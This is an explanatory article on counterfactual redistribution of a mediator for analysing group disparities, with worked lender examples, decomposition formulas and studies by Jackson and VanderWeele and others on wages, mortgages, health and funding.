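# What counterfactual redistribution of a mediator achieves for group disparities in automated decisions, and its limits

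## Group disparities, mediators and the counterfactual question

Counterfactual redistribution of a mediator is a way of calculating how much of a gap between two groups would close if both had the same distribution of a variable that helps produce it. The variable may be a test score, a credit score or years of schooling, and the gap may be in wages, health or the decisions of an automated system. The method grew out of work on group differences in demography, economics and epidemiology. It is called "counterfactual" because nobody has observed the two groups with the same distribution.

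Take an imaginary mortgage lender whose model reads each applicant's credit score and down payment and has no access to group membership. With scores sorted into a high and a low band, its record looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants in the high band | 70% | 40% |
| Approval rate, high band | 90% | 85% |
| Approval rate, low band | 40% | 35% |
| Approval rate overall | 75% | 55% |

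The model's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for group B than for group A. Part of the gap arises because fewer applicants from group B have credit scores in the high band. Another part arises because applicants from group B tend to make smaller down payments, which lowers their approval rate by five percentage points within each band. How many more applicants from group B would the model approve if their credit scores followed group A's distribution and everything else about them stayed the same?

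American mortgage data show a similar pattern. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means, and that race-blind automated underwriting systems approve them less often. Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial disparity in lenders' denials, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points that they attribute at least partly to risk factors missing from their data. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) used nearly all US mortgage applications and put more emphasis on the remaining disparities. The gaps in approval and pricing shrank after they accounted for creditworthiness but were still large enough to matter economically.

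Both studies compare applicants with similar records. A regulator can learn something about unequal treatment from these comparisons, but not what would happen if the scores changed, which is a causal question.

### The vocabulary, and a diagram

A disparity is a difference between groups in the distribution or average of an outcome, whether just or unjust, though much of the health literature uses the word only for unjust differences. A mediator is a variable that may carry part of the link between group membership and the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14% higher than women's. Men and women differed in their choice of department, and that choice affected their chance of admission, so department is a mediator. How much of the gap ran through department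 matters because a university that considered gender directly would be breaking the rules, while one that admitted by department might not be.

A confounder is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. For the lender, family background is the obvious candidate, because growing up with money helps a person both get a good credit score and make a down payment. Applicants with high scores will therefore be approved more often than applicants with low scores, partly because of the score itself and partly because family money helped with the down payment.

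A causal diagram represents such beliefs graphically. Each arrow stands for a possible direct influence of one variable on another, and a missing arrow stands for the assumption that there is none.

```
  . . . . .  Family background -------------------+
  :            |            |                     |
  :            v            v                     v
Group -----> Score -----> Decision -----> Downstream outcome
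```

The dotted line marks an association in which neither variable causes the other. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) use a similar diagram in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, and explain both of the associated variables by history. Because of slavery and Jim Crow, the segregation laws of the American South, Black children more often grow up in poor families and near worse schools. The arrow from group to score represents how other people and institutions treat a person because of their group. Their example is a school that places Black pupils on less demanding courses, with effects that build up over the years. A gap in scores can come from either source or from both.

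In the lender's case, the arrow from family background to the decision represents the down payment. If a loan officer treated the two groups differently, the diagram would also need an arrow directly from group to decision. A realistic study would probably need another from group to the downstream outcome, since a borrower who faces discrimination at work may find it harder to repay. The analyst has to draw on knowledge of the setting to choose the arrows because, as Plečko and Bareinboim stress, purely statistical measures of fairness cannot distinguish causal mechanisms even with unlimited data.

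### Decisions and consequences, scores and skills

The decision is the system's output, here an approval or a refusal. The downstream outcome is what happens to the person later, such as whether the borrower repays, keeps the house or builds wealth. Changing the scores can close the gap between groups in approvals but leave the gap in downstream outcomes unchanged, or widen it if the newly approved borrowers default.

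In a study of research funding, the size of the remaining gap depended on which mediator was equalized. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to give every proposal a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9, after which a panel discussed roughly the better half. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) uses data from 2014 to 2016, in which panels discussed 56.4% of proposals from white lead researchers and 43.9% of those from Black ones. If the preliminary scores of Black applicants had followed the distribution among comparable white applicants, the estimated gap would have been 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalizing degrees, career stage and the funding of the applicant's institution hardly changed the gap, and neither did equalizing the type of application or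 the part of the agency that handled it.

Prakash and colleagues point out that this result was not guaranteed, because a single reviewer could bring a low-scoring proposal back for discussion. Still, a score that mostly determines a decision will usually account for most of the gap in that decision. The result traces the disparity to the scores but does not explain why reviewers gave Black applicants worse ones, so Prakash and colleagues recommend looking at earlier causes. It also covers only selection for discussion. Whether a proposal is funded depends on a second score, given after discussion, and on the funding institute's budgets and priorities.

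The score a system reads also differs from the trait it is meant to measure. At the NIH, the recorded score stands in for the quality of a proposal, and a credit score stands in for a person's ability and readiness to repay. Adding forty points to the credit score of every applicant in group B would raise approvals immediately without making anyone better able to meet a mortgage payment. Helping those applicants pay down their debts would first make them safer borrowers, and approvals would rise once their recorded scores reflected the change.

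In Jackson and VanderWeele's data, nearly all of the mediator's effect on the outcome comes from skill rather than from the recorded score. Their mediator is a score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which a group of young Americans took around 1980, and one of their outcomes is the hourly wage of the same people in 2006 or 2007. Few of the employers who set those wages can have seen the test results, so changing the recorded score would presumably have changed nobody's pay. The analysis is therefore of interest only if the score is a fair proxy for what people had learned, and Jackson and VanderWeele treat it as one. To show the difference in the diagram, one would split the score into two points, skill and the recorded score. Skill would have arrows to the recorded score and to the downstream outcome, and the recorded score would have an arrow only to the decision.

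### "Explained" and "unexplained" gaps

The arithmetic is much older than its causal interpretation. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two populations, into two parts. One part comes from differences in composition, such as one population being older, and the other from different rates among people of the same age, sex or race.

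Her method also applies to the lender. Averaging the two groups' approval rates within each band gives 87.5% for the high band and 37.5% for the low one. The share of applicants in the high band is 30 percentage points higher in group A than in group B, and the share in the low band is 30 points lower. This difference in composition accounts for 0.30 × 87.5 − 0.30 × 37.5 = 15 points of the gap. The other 5 points come from group B's lower approval rates within each band.

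The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version for wages in 1973, and neither cited Kitagawa. The analyst fits one regression for each group, relating pay to characteristics such as schooling and experience, and then divides the gap in average pay into two parts. The "explained" part comes from differences in the groups' average characteristics, and the "unexplained" part from differences in how much pay goes with a given characteristic. Oaxaca read the second part as an estimate of discrimination against women. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) showed in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that Kitagawa's method is the special case in which the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The lender's table meets all three conditions. Later work, reviewed in *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin,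 Lemieux and Firpo, 2010), extended the approach beyond averages to quantiles, variances and measures of inequality.

The labels "explained" and "unexplained" do not show how much of a gap is due to discrimination. The lender's unexplained 5 points come from down payments, a variable missing from the table, and involve no unequal treatment by the model. The explained 15 points, however, may reflect discrimination if discrimination lowered group B's scores. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of ethnic and gender gaps in Britain, states that the decomposition assumes no causal ordering among the variables. This makes the method easy to apply, but it also means that "explained" refers to statistical association.

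The explained part predicts the effect of changing scores only if the score causes the difference in approval between the bands. In group B that difference is 50 points, so moving 30% of the group into the high band would raise its approval rate by 15 points. But suppose that applicants with high scores also tend to come from richer families and make larger down payments, and that between two applicants of the same background the higher band adds only 30 points to the chance of approval. Redistribution would then raise group B's approval rate by 9 points, leaving a gap of 11 points instead of the 5 the decomposition suggested. Jackson and VanderWeele call causal readings of these decompositions "highly questionable" when the analyst has not dealt with confounding, though they also show that with suitable adjustment the old formulas can give the causal answer.

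### Intervening on the mediator

Later work builds on a causal interpretation by Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson. Epidemiologists routinely included race in regressions and reported its coefficient as an "effect of race", often without saying what that meant. VanderWeele and Robinson (2013), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, a working paper that the journal *Epidemiology* published the following year, proposed a modest answer. If the regression also includes socioeconomic status early in life, the race coefficient can, under certain conditions, measure how much of a disparity would remain if the groups had the same distribution of early socioeconomic status. If it includes adult status too, the analyst can split the disparity into the part that equalizing adult status would eliminate (the disparity reduction) and the part that would remain (the residual disparity).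 These may be numerically equal to the explained and unexplained parts of an older decomposition, but they now describe the result of a hypothetical intervention, so they can be wrong about what that intervention would do.

The step depends on potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the value an outcome would take for a given person if some variable had a given value. An applicant with a low score has one potential decision under that score and another under a high score. The lender sees only the first, but it makes sense to ask about the second because people's scores do change and we can describe what it would take to change them. VanderWeele and Robinson define potential outcomes for different values of the mediator but not for different races. They use race only to sort people into the groups whose averages the analyst compares. In *Rejoinder* (2014), a short reply to commentators,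 they confirmed that they wanted a causal interpretation that did not require hypothetical interventions to alter race itself.

Redistribution starts from the existing disparity, whatever its causes, including history and discrimination, and changes only the score in the hypothetical world. The analyst therefore never has to say what would have happened to a particular applicant had she been white. That question is hard even to state, because it is unclear whether she would have the same parents, live on the same street or attend the same school. An analyst who estimates an effect of race must settle such matters, and must also separate what follows from a person's race from what had become associated with that race historically, before the person was born.

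In studying the gender pay gap, Didden (2024), in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, distinguishes the average wage if everyone in the population were a woman from the average wage of people who are women. Estimating the first requires a causal effect of gender and the assumptions that come with it. The second is an ordinary survey average, and a researcher can ask how it would change if women's working lives resembled men's. Using 2017 data from western Germany, Didden estimated that the gap in log hourly wages would fall by up to 86% if women and men had the same distribution of ten characteristics, including full-time work and work experience. This analysis did not require an estimate of the effect of being a woman on pay.

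The method still needs causal assumptions, but they now concern the mediator. The analyst must assume that the score affects the decision about as much as the adjusted data suggest, and confounding by family background or a related unmeasured factor can make that assumption wrong. The residual disparity is the gap that would remain after one particular change, not the effect of race or a measure of discrimination. VanderWeele and Robinson also discussed a stronger interpretation, in which the race coefficient captures the joint effect of skin color, parents' skin color, genetic background and cultural context. This would require an analyst to treat all of these as things that someone could in principle change, and to control for whatever confounds them. Philosophers and statisticians still dispute whether race can be a cause in any such sense. Jackson and VanderWeele, who extended the method,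 take no side because their calculation does not depend on the answer.

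## What the calculation does to a disparity

Redistribution keeps one group's link between score and outcome and swaps in the other group's scores. In symbols, let *a* and *b* stand for groups A and B, *m* for a value of the mediator, and Y = 1 for approval. If group B had the scores of group A, its approval rate would be

```
redistributed rate for b  =  Σₘ  P(Y = 1 | m, b) × P(m | a)
```

Here P(Y = 1 | m, b) is the approval rate among applicants from group B with score m, P(m | a) is the share of group A with that score, and the sum is over all possible scores. Replacing P(m | a) with P(m | b) would give group B's actual approval rate, so redistribution changes only the weight given to each score.

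The disparity reduction is the redistributed rate minus group B's actual rate. The residual disparity is group A's actual rate minus the redistributed rate, and the two add up to the original gap. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, define the two parts this way and leave group A unchanged. Lundberg (2024) uses a different term, the title of his paper *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, for the amount by which a gap would close if someone equalized a treatment, such as access to college.

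The formula predicts the effect of changing scores only if the analyst has first adjusted for confounders such as family background.

### An example with three score bands

Imagine a second lender, which sorts credit scores into three bands:

| | Low | Middle | High | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of group B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
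| Approval rate, group A | 20% | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| Approval rate, group B | 10% | 40% | 70% | 31% |

The gap is 28 percentage points. Giving group B the scores of group A raises its approval rate to 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 49%. That removes 18 points of the gap and leaves 10, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates within every band.

The same calculation works for outcomes with many possible values, such as wages. Suppose that 60% of people in group B with low scores earn less than $15 an hour, against 30% of those with middling scores and 10% of those with high ones. With group B's own scores, 41% of the group earn less than $15. With group A's scores the figure would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 26%. Repeating this for every wage y gives the whole redistributed distribution:

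```
share of b at or below y  =  Σₘ  P(Y ≤ y | m, b) × P(m | a)
```

The analyst can then read off the median, or the wage that the poorest tenth of the group fall below. The order matters because a group's median is not generally the average of the medians of its parts. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, worked out the statistical theory for such distributions, including confidence bands for an entire curve. They also compared periods instead of groups, and found that the fall in union membership explained little of the rise in American wage inequality during the 1980s, while the falling real value of the minimum wage played an important part.

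### Why the direction matters

If group B's approval rates are instead 10%, 30% and 50%, and the rest of the table stays the same, group B's overall rate falls to 24% and the gap grows to 35 points. Giving group B the scores of group A raises group B's rate to 36%, which removes 12 points of the gap. An analyst could instead give group A the scores of group B, which would lower group A's rate from 59% to 41% and remove 18 points.

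The two answers differ because the remaining gap is an average of the gaps within the bands, which are now 10, 20 and 30 points. Giving both groups group A's scores puts half of all applicants in the high band, where the gap is widest, while giving both group B's scores puts half in the low band, where it is narrowest. In the original example the gap was 10 points in every band, so it made no difference which group's scores were used.

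Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, argue that the choice depends on which group the intervention targets. Their example is the effect of college graduation on the income gap between people with richer and poorer parents. Raising the poorer group's graduation rate changes the gap only if graduating raises incomes in that group, so the calculation should use the average effect of graduation there. An intervention on the richer group would call for that group's effect. By this reasoning, 12 points is the right answer for the effect of improving group B's scores. The 18 points describe the effect of lowering group A's scores, which hardly anyone proposes.

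The choice is harder for someone who only wants to know how much of the gap is "due to" scores. Kitagawa's method averages the two directions and would give 15 points, which is the effect of neither intervention. Economists call this the index number problem and have known about it since Oaxaca's 1973 paper. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the choice can change the sign of the answer as well as its size, using intensive care records in which the outcome was death in hospital and the groups were men and women.

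Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Giving women the men's measurements at admission raised women's estimated mortality by 2.1 points, which suggests that the men arrived in worse condition. Giving men the women's measurements also raised men's estimated mortality, by 0.7 points, which suggests that the women arrived in worse condition. This can happen if a measurement such as heart rate is associated with higher mortality in one sex and lower mortality in the other.

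The 0.7 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero, which weakens the example. Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise on 139 overlapping or separate subsets of the records. Ordinary linear regression gave at least one change of sign in 27 of them, but only 2 were significant at the 5% level. A transformer model pretrained on tabular data did worse, with 76 changes of sign, 19 of them significant. More flexible models therefore do not remove the problem. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both directions.

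A change of sign is much less likely for a lender. If approval rates rise with the score in both groups and group A has better scores throughout, better scores must help group B and worse scores must hurt group A. The direction of the redistribution can still change the size of the answer by half, as in the example above.

### When the gap vanishes, shrinks or widens

Subtracting the redistributed rate from group A's actual rate gives a formula for what remains:

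```
residual  =  Σₘ  [ P(Y = 1 | m, a) − P(Y = 1 | m, b) ] × P(m | a)
```

If the two groups have the same approval rate at every score, each term is zero and so is the residual gap. This happens when group affects the outcome only through the mediator. Suppose the lender approved 20%, 50% and 80% of group B's applicants in the three bands, just as it does for group A. Group B's overall rate would be 41%, and redistribution would raise it to 59%, the same as group A's. The residual gap can also be zero by coincidence, if group A's advantage at some scores offsets group B's at others, but a different target distribution would then produce a gap.

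More often the gap only shrinks, because something other than the mediator also contributes to it. It shrinks more when the groups differ more in the mediator and when the mediator affects the outcome more strongly. Jackson and colleagues studied 25,287 Black and white patients with high blood pressure in a Johns Hopkins primary care system. Doctors started or stepped up medication 1.9 percentage points less often for Black patients than for white patients with similar clinical needs. About six months later, uncontrolled blood pressure was 5.5 percentage points more common among Black patients, after adjustment for age and sex.

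Jackson and colleagues estimated that removing the difference in treatment would barely change the difference in blood pressure control. Even if every change of medication had brought a patient's blood pressure under control, treating an extra 1.9 patients in every hundred could have closed only about a third of the gap. The result means that the difference in medication use in this health system was too small to explain much of the gap, not that the medication fails to work.

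Redistribution can also widen a gap if group B already has better scores but gets worse results at each score. Suppose the two groups' scores in the table were swapped, and the lender approved 10%, 30% and 50% of group B's applicants in the three bands. Group B's approval rate would be 36% and group A's 41%, a gap of 5 points. Giving group B the scores of group A would then lower group B's rate to 24% and widen the gap to 17 points. Similarly, if women had more schooling than men but earned less at each level, giving them men's schooling would widen the pay gap.

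Redistribution can also reverse a gap. Suppose the scores are the original ones, but the lender approves 30%, 60% and 90% of group B's applicants in the three bands, perhaps because they have steadier jobs. Group B's approval rate is then 51%, 8 points below group A's. Redistribution raises it to 69%, 10 points above group A's, so the gap is larger than before and now favors group B.

In Jackson and VanderWeele's data on physical health in middle age, Black men scored 0.14 standard deviations below white men. When the calculation equalized both test scores and childhood circumstances, Black men came out 0.05 standard deviations ahead, which the published table records as a 137% reduction. The standard error was 0.07, so the data are also consistent with the gap closing without reversing. Because the initial gap was so small, the percentage is hard to interpret, and it is better to look at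 the remaining difference.

### Equal averages are not enough

Redistribution replaces the whole distribution of scores, whereas equalizing only the groups' average scores could leave a gap in approvals. Suppose both groups have the same average and normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores, and the lender's cutoff is one standard deviation above the average for group A. Then 15.9% of group A pass. If group B's scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation 0.8 times as large, the same cutoff is 1.25 of group B's standard deviations above the average, so only 10.6% of group B pass.

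A lenient cutoff reverses the advantage. When the cutoff is one standard deviation below the average, 84.1% of group A and 89.4% of group B pass. A group with a narrow spread has fewer people at both extremes, which hurts it when the lender accepts only exceptional applicants and helps it when the lender rejects only the worst.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, studied this pattern in a model of hiring and admissions. The two groups have the same average and spread of true quality, but the selector's estimates are noisier for one group. A selector who takes the candidates with the highest estimates will choose a smaller share of the less noisy group when fewer than half of all candidates get in, and a smaller share of the noisier group when more than half do. A difference in the spread of the estimates may therefore come from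 the measurement rather than from the candidates. Their example is college recruiters, who may judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad.

Averages are enough if the mediator is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a patient got more medication, because its average determines its whole distribution. They are also enough if each extra point on the score adds the same amount to the chance of approval, as a linear regression assumes. A cutoff badly violates that assumption, because an extra point matters only to applicants close to it.

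### When the decision rule is known

When people make the decisions, an analyst has to estimate how approvals would change if scores were different. This part is easier with an automated system because anyone who has the model can change its inputs and rerun it.

Suppose a model approves every applicant who has a high score and a down payment of at least 10%, and nobody else. In group B, 40% of applicants have high scores. Three-quarters of them can make the down payment, so the model approves 30% of the group. Only a quarter of the low scorers can make the down payment. In group A, 70% of applicants have high scores. The basic formula applies the 75% approval rate of group B's existing high scorers to group A's 70% share, which gives a redistributed rate of 0.70 × 75% = 52.5%.

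That figure is too high, because the applicants who move up would have smaller down payments than those who already have high scores. The lender can calculate the correct figure from its own files by picking half of group B's low scorers at random, changing their scores to high, leaving their down payments unchanged and running the model again. These applicants make up 30% of the group and a quarter of them now pass, so the approval rate rises by 7.5 points to 37.5%. The lender doesn't need to estimate the effect of scores on approvals or know why high scorers tend to have more savings.

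*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the inputs of an algorithm are causes of its output, and that such a calculation needs no other causal knowledge. The argument depends on distinguishing a person's true features from the values someone enters into the algorithm. The lender's test is exact for the entered values, but it does not cover what would happen if applicants actually improved their credit, since someone who pays off her debts to raise her score may have less left for a down payment.

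The test also requires access to the model, which a bank has and an outside researcher usually lacks. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring how much each input contributes to a disparity by changing inputs and observing the outputs. It also offers a measure that uses only the observed inputs and decisions, for cases where the analyst cannot run the model or where the inputs do not fully determine the decision, such as when a lender's staff can overrule the model.

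Other researchers have run the calculation backwards. In *On the Direction of Discrimination*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018) take a fixed model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and look for changes to each group's inputs that would make its predictions statistically indistinguishable between the groups. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) similarly alters input distributions to reduce a classifier's disparity without retraining it. In both cases the changes affect the model's inputs but not anyone's actual chance of reoffending.

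The simplest rule approves everyone whose score reaches a single cutoff, based on nothing else. A group's approval rate is then the share of its members who score at or above the cutoff. Once the two groups have the same distribution of scores, they have the same approval rate, whatever the cutoff and whatever made their scores differ before. This follows from arithmetic alone, so finding it in a study provides no new information about the lender.

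Predicting downstream outcomes requires causal assumptions, because no one has a program that turns credit scores into repayments. An analyst can replace approval with repayment in the formula, but the result predicts the effect of changing scores only if people who reach a given score through the change repay as often as people who already had it. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a similar condition for an earlier study of house prices near hazardous waste. Cleaning up a site changes how far houses are from the nearest hazard, and predicting the new prices from the old ones requires assuming that the cleanup does not change how buyers value a house with given characteristics. For the lender, the assumption may hold if applicants raise their scores by paying down debt, but not if someone merely adds points to the recorded scores.

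## Equalizing a test score with or without equalizing family background

Test scores in adolescence predict wages in middle age fairly well. Jackson and VanderWeele asked how much of the pay gap between Black and white American men would close if both groups had the same distribution of scores. The question is ambiguous because Black children more often grow up poor, and poor children tend to score lower. An analyst must therefore decide whether the hypothetical change should also remove the part of the score gap that comes from poverty.

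### The survey and an earlier result

The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began following a sample of Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. The men in the main analysis were 42 to 44 when the survey recorded their wages. Their test score combines arithmetic, mathematics and verbal ability, with verbal ability counted twice. White men averaged 0.45 standard deviations above the mean for their age and Black men 0.58 below it, a difference of about one standard deviation.

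About 49% of the Black men and 10% of the white men had grown up in poverty, and the Black men's childhood families had, on average, about half the income of the white men's. In middle age, the Black men earned an average of $17.40 an hour and the white men $26.10.

The economist Roland Fryer had already found in this survey that controlling for test scores shrank the gap in log wages by 72%. He had not controlled for family background, so part of the reduction could have come from differences in upbringing. Jackson and VanderWeele added three measures of childhood socioeconomic status ("childhood status"): the mother's schooling, the household's income and whether the household was poor.

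### Four interventions

Each of their hypothetical interventions changes something about the Black men and leaves the white men as they are. The 2017 preprint, a revised version of which appeared in the journal *Epidemiology* in 2018, gives these results for log wages, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Intervention | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalize childhood status | −0.41 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.05) | 26% |
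| Equalize scores among men of the same childhood status | −0.30 (0.05) | −0.11 (0.05) | 65% |
| Equalize childhood status and scores | −0.41 (0.04) | −0.11 (0.05) | 74% |
| Equalize scores alone | −0.41 (0.04) | −0.14 (0.10) | 66% |

A gap of −0.41 in log wages means that a typical Black man earned about 34% less than a typical white man. A gap of −0.14 would mean about 13% less.

Equalizing childhood status gives Black men the same childhood status as white men and lets their test scores change as a result. The 26% therefore includes any effect of higher childhood status on wages through test scores. Equalizing both variables reduces the wage gap the most, but equalizing test scores alone achieves most of that reduction.

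The two interventions on scores have similar percentage reductions, but this is misleading because the percentages refer to different gaps. Equalizing scores among men of the same childhood status, a conditional redistribution, removes 65% of the gap of −0.30 in log wages between Black and white men who grew up in similar circumstances. Equalizing scores alone, a marginal redistribution, removes 66% of the gap of −0.41 between all Black and all white men. The conditional version removes 0.19 of log wages, which is only 46% of the full gap, and in Jackson and VanderWeele's linear model it would leave a gap of −0.22 between the two groups as a whole.

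The estimate of the gap that remains after equalizing scores alone is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.10 gives a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with a small reduction in the gap and with no remaining gap. They can't show whether also equalizing childhood status would reduce the gap further.

Fryer's omission of childhood status made little difference. When Jackson and VanderWeele repeated his analysis without adjusting for it, the remaining gap was −0.13 and the reduction was 69%, compared with 66% with the adjustment. This comparison covers only the three measures they had, so aspects of family background that the survey missed could still matter.

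### What background leaves behind

A small example shows why conditioning on background preserves so much of the gap. Imagine two groups of school leavers. In group A 10% come from poor families, and in group B 50% do. The share with high test scores depends on both group and background:

| Share with high scores | Poor families | Richer families | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 70% | 66% |
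| Group B | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Suppose a low scorer from a poor family has a 20% chance of getting a good job. A high score adds 30 percentage points to that chance and a richer family adds 10, in both groups. Then 48.8% of group A and 37% of group B get good jobs, a gap of 11.8 points.

Conditional redistribution gives poor members of group B the scores of poor members of group A, and does the same for richer members. Now 50% of group B have high scores and 40% get good jobs. The gap between the whole groups is still 8.8 points, although the gap between people of the same background falls from 3 points to zero. An analyst who compares only people of the same background would therefore report that the disparity had disappeared.

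Most of the remaining disparity comes from differences in scores. In group A, 66% score high, compared with 50% in group B, because group B has more poor families and poor children in both groups score badly. Jackson and VanderWeele make the same criticism of conditional redistribution, which gives poor Black children the same distribution of scores as poor white children, whose scores are already low.

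Marginal redistribution gives everyone in group B a 66% chance of a high score, whatever their background. The group's share with good jobs rises to 44.8%, leaving a gap of 4 points. The remaining gap comes from the advantages that richer families provide apart from scores, which the intervention does not change.

With x for family background, m for the score and Y for the outcome, the average outcome in group B under each intervention is:

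```
conditional:  Σₓ Σₘ  E[Y | m, x, b] × P(m | x, a) × P(x | b)

marginal:     Σₓ Σₘ  E[Y | m, x, b] × P(m | a)    × P(x | b)
```

Here E[Y | m, x, b] is the average outcome among members of group B with score m and background x. Both formulas keep group B's own distribution of backgrounds, P(x | b), and both estimate a score's effect by comparing people of the same background. They differ only in whether the new scores depend on background. An analyst can therefore adjust for a confounder without equalizing it, which was the main methodological advance of Jackson and VanderWeele's paper. Standard mediation analysis adjusts for background by comparing people who share it, so it omits the gap that background causes.

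The marginal version requires the share of poor group B members with high scores to rise from 20% to 66%, more than double the share among poor members of group A. Family background then no longer predicts scores in group B, though it still does in group A. Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that equalizing scores alone implies educational equity across class as well as race. They still think it may be more feasible, at least in the short run, than equalizing the circumstances in which children grow up.

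### The formula for scores alone

Jackson and VanderWeele obtained their estimates from a series of linear regressions. In simplified form, leaving out age and other covariates, these are:

```
log wage = φ₀ + φ₁·r
log wage = γ₀ + γ₁·r + γ₂·x
log wage = θ₀ + θ₁·r + θ₂·x + θ₃·m
```

The variable r is 1 for Black men and 0 for white men, x is childhood status, and m is the test score. The coefficients on r are the wage gaps in the results table. The full gap is φ₁ = −0.41, the gap at equal childhood status is γ₁ = −0.30, and the gap at equal childhood status and test scores is θ₁ = −0.11.

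Suppose now that Black men had white men's scores but kept their own childhoods. In the last regression, the score term would be the same on average for both groups and would cancel. If d is the difference in average childhood status (Black minus white), what remains is:

```
residual = θ₁ + θ₂·d
```

The other two regressions supply d. The full gap must equal the gap at equal childhood status plus whatever the difference in childhood status contributes, so φ₁ = γ₁ + γ₂·d, which gives d = (φ₁ − γ₁)/γ₂. Substituting this, and subtracting the residual from the full gap, gives:

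```
residual  = θ₁ + (θ₂/γ₂)·(φ₁ − γ₁)

reduction = (γ₁ − θ₁) + (1 − θ₂/γ₂)·(φ₁ − γ₁)
```

The term γ₁ − θ₁ is −0.19, the amount that equalizing scores removes among men of the same childhood status. The term φ₁ − γ₁ is −0.11, the part of the gap that comes from childhood status. Equalizing scores also removes some of that part, because a poor childhood lowers wages partly by lowering test scores.

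The ratio θ₂/γ₂ determines how much. The coefficient γ₂ measures the whole effect of childhood status on wages, and θ₂ measures the effect that is left among men with equal scores. The published percentages imply a ratio of about 0.3, so roughly 70% of the effect of childhood status runs through scores. Equalizing scores then removes 0.7 × 0.11, or about 0.08, in addition to the 0.19. The total is 0.27, which is two-thirds of 0.41. (One line in the preprint's appendix omits the "1 −" from the formula, but the main text has it right.)

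If childhood status affected wages only through scores, θ₂ would be zero, and equalizing scores alone would reduce the disparity as much as equalizing both variables. If none of its effect went through scores, θ₂ would equal γ₂, and equalizing scores alone would reduce the disparity by only 0.19, the same as conditional redistribution.

In a linear model, multiplying the difference in average scores by θ₃, the wage difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in test score, gives the same reduction more simply. Since the groups' scores differ by about 1.03 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.27 implies that θ₃ is about 0.26. A Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition would attribute the same amount of the gap to scores if its regression included childhood status. But Jackson and colleagues point out that users of that method do not typically choose the other variables to include the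 mediator's confounders and exclude its consequences.

The simple formula assumes that a given increase in test scores or childhood status raises Black men's wages as much as white men's. Jackson and VanderWeele doubt that this holds for childhood status. The sums given earlier for the marginal and conditional interventions do not require this assumption, but estimating them well takes more data.

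Their actual calculation was also more complicated, because it used three measures of childhood status instead of one. The formula for three measures repeatedly divides one estimated coefficient by another. These ratios can vary widely across the 1,000 resampled datasets used to compute the standard errors, which may be why the standard error for scores alone is twice as large as the others.

### Incarceration, health and a younger cohort

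About 22% of the Black men and 7% of the white men in the survey had ever been in jail or prison. Jackson and VanderWeele measured this gap as an odds ratio, the odds for Black men divided by the odds for white men, so a value of 1 means no gap. They measured health with a questionnaire on physical functioning and expressed the health gap in standard deviations.

| Intervention | Incarceration, odds ratio | Health, standard deviations |
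|---|---|---|
| None | 3.54 (1.17) | −0.14 (0.05) |
| Equalize childhood status | 2.39 (1.21) | −0.04 (0.06) |
| Equalize childhood status and scores | 1.49 (1.21) | 0.05 (0.07) |
| Equalize scores alone | 1.86 (1.25) | −0.02 (0.07) |

The standard errors for incarceration are evidently multiplicative, so an odds ratio of 1.86 with a standard error of 1.25 has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.9. Equalizing scores alone would remove about two-thirds of the odds ratio's excess over 1. Conditional redistribution would reduce the odds ratio from 2.39 to 1.49 among men of the same childhood status.

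I would be wary of a causal reading of the incarceration result, though — 

the measure includes sentences from before the survey began, and a score on a later test cannot have caused those. The formula for odds ratios is also an approximation for rare outcomes, and 22% is not very rare.

The health gap is too small to tell the interventions' effects apart. The gap remaining after each one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so equalizing childhood status may reduce the gap as much as equalizing scores does. Conditional redistribution would move the gap from −0.04 to 0.05 among men of the same childhood status.

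Jackson and VanderWeele also analyzed a second cohort, who were 12 to 16 when they enrolled in the survey in 1997 and 22 to 27 when their wages were recorded. Equalizing scores alone would reduce their wage gap by only 32%, from −0.19 (0.02) to −0.13 (0.03). The odds ratio for unemployment, which was too rare in the older cohort to analyze, would fall from 2.86 (1.15) to 2.21 (1.17).

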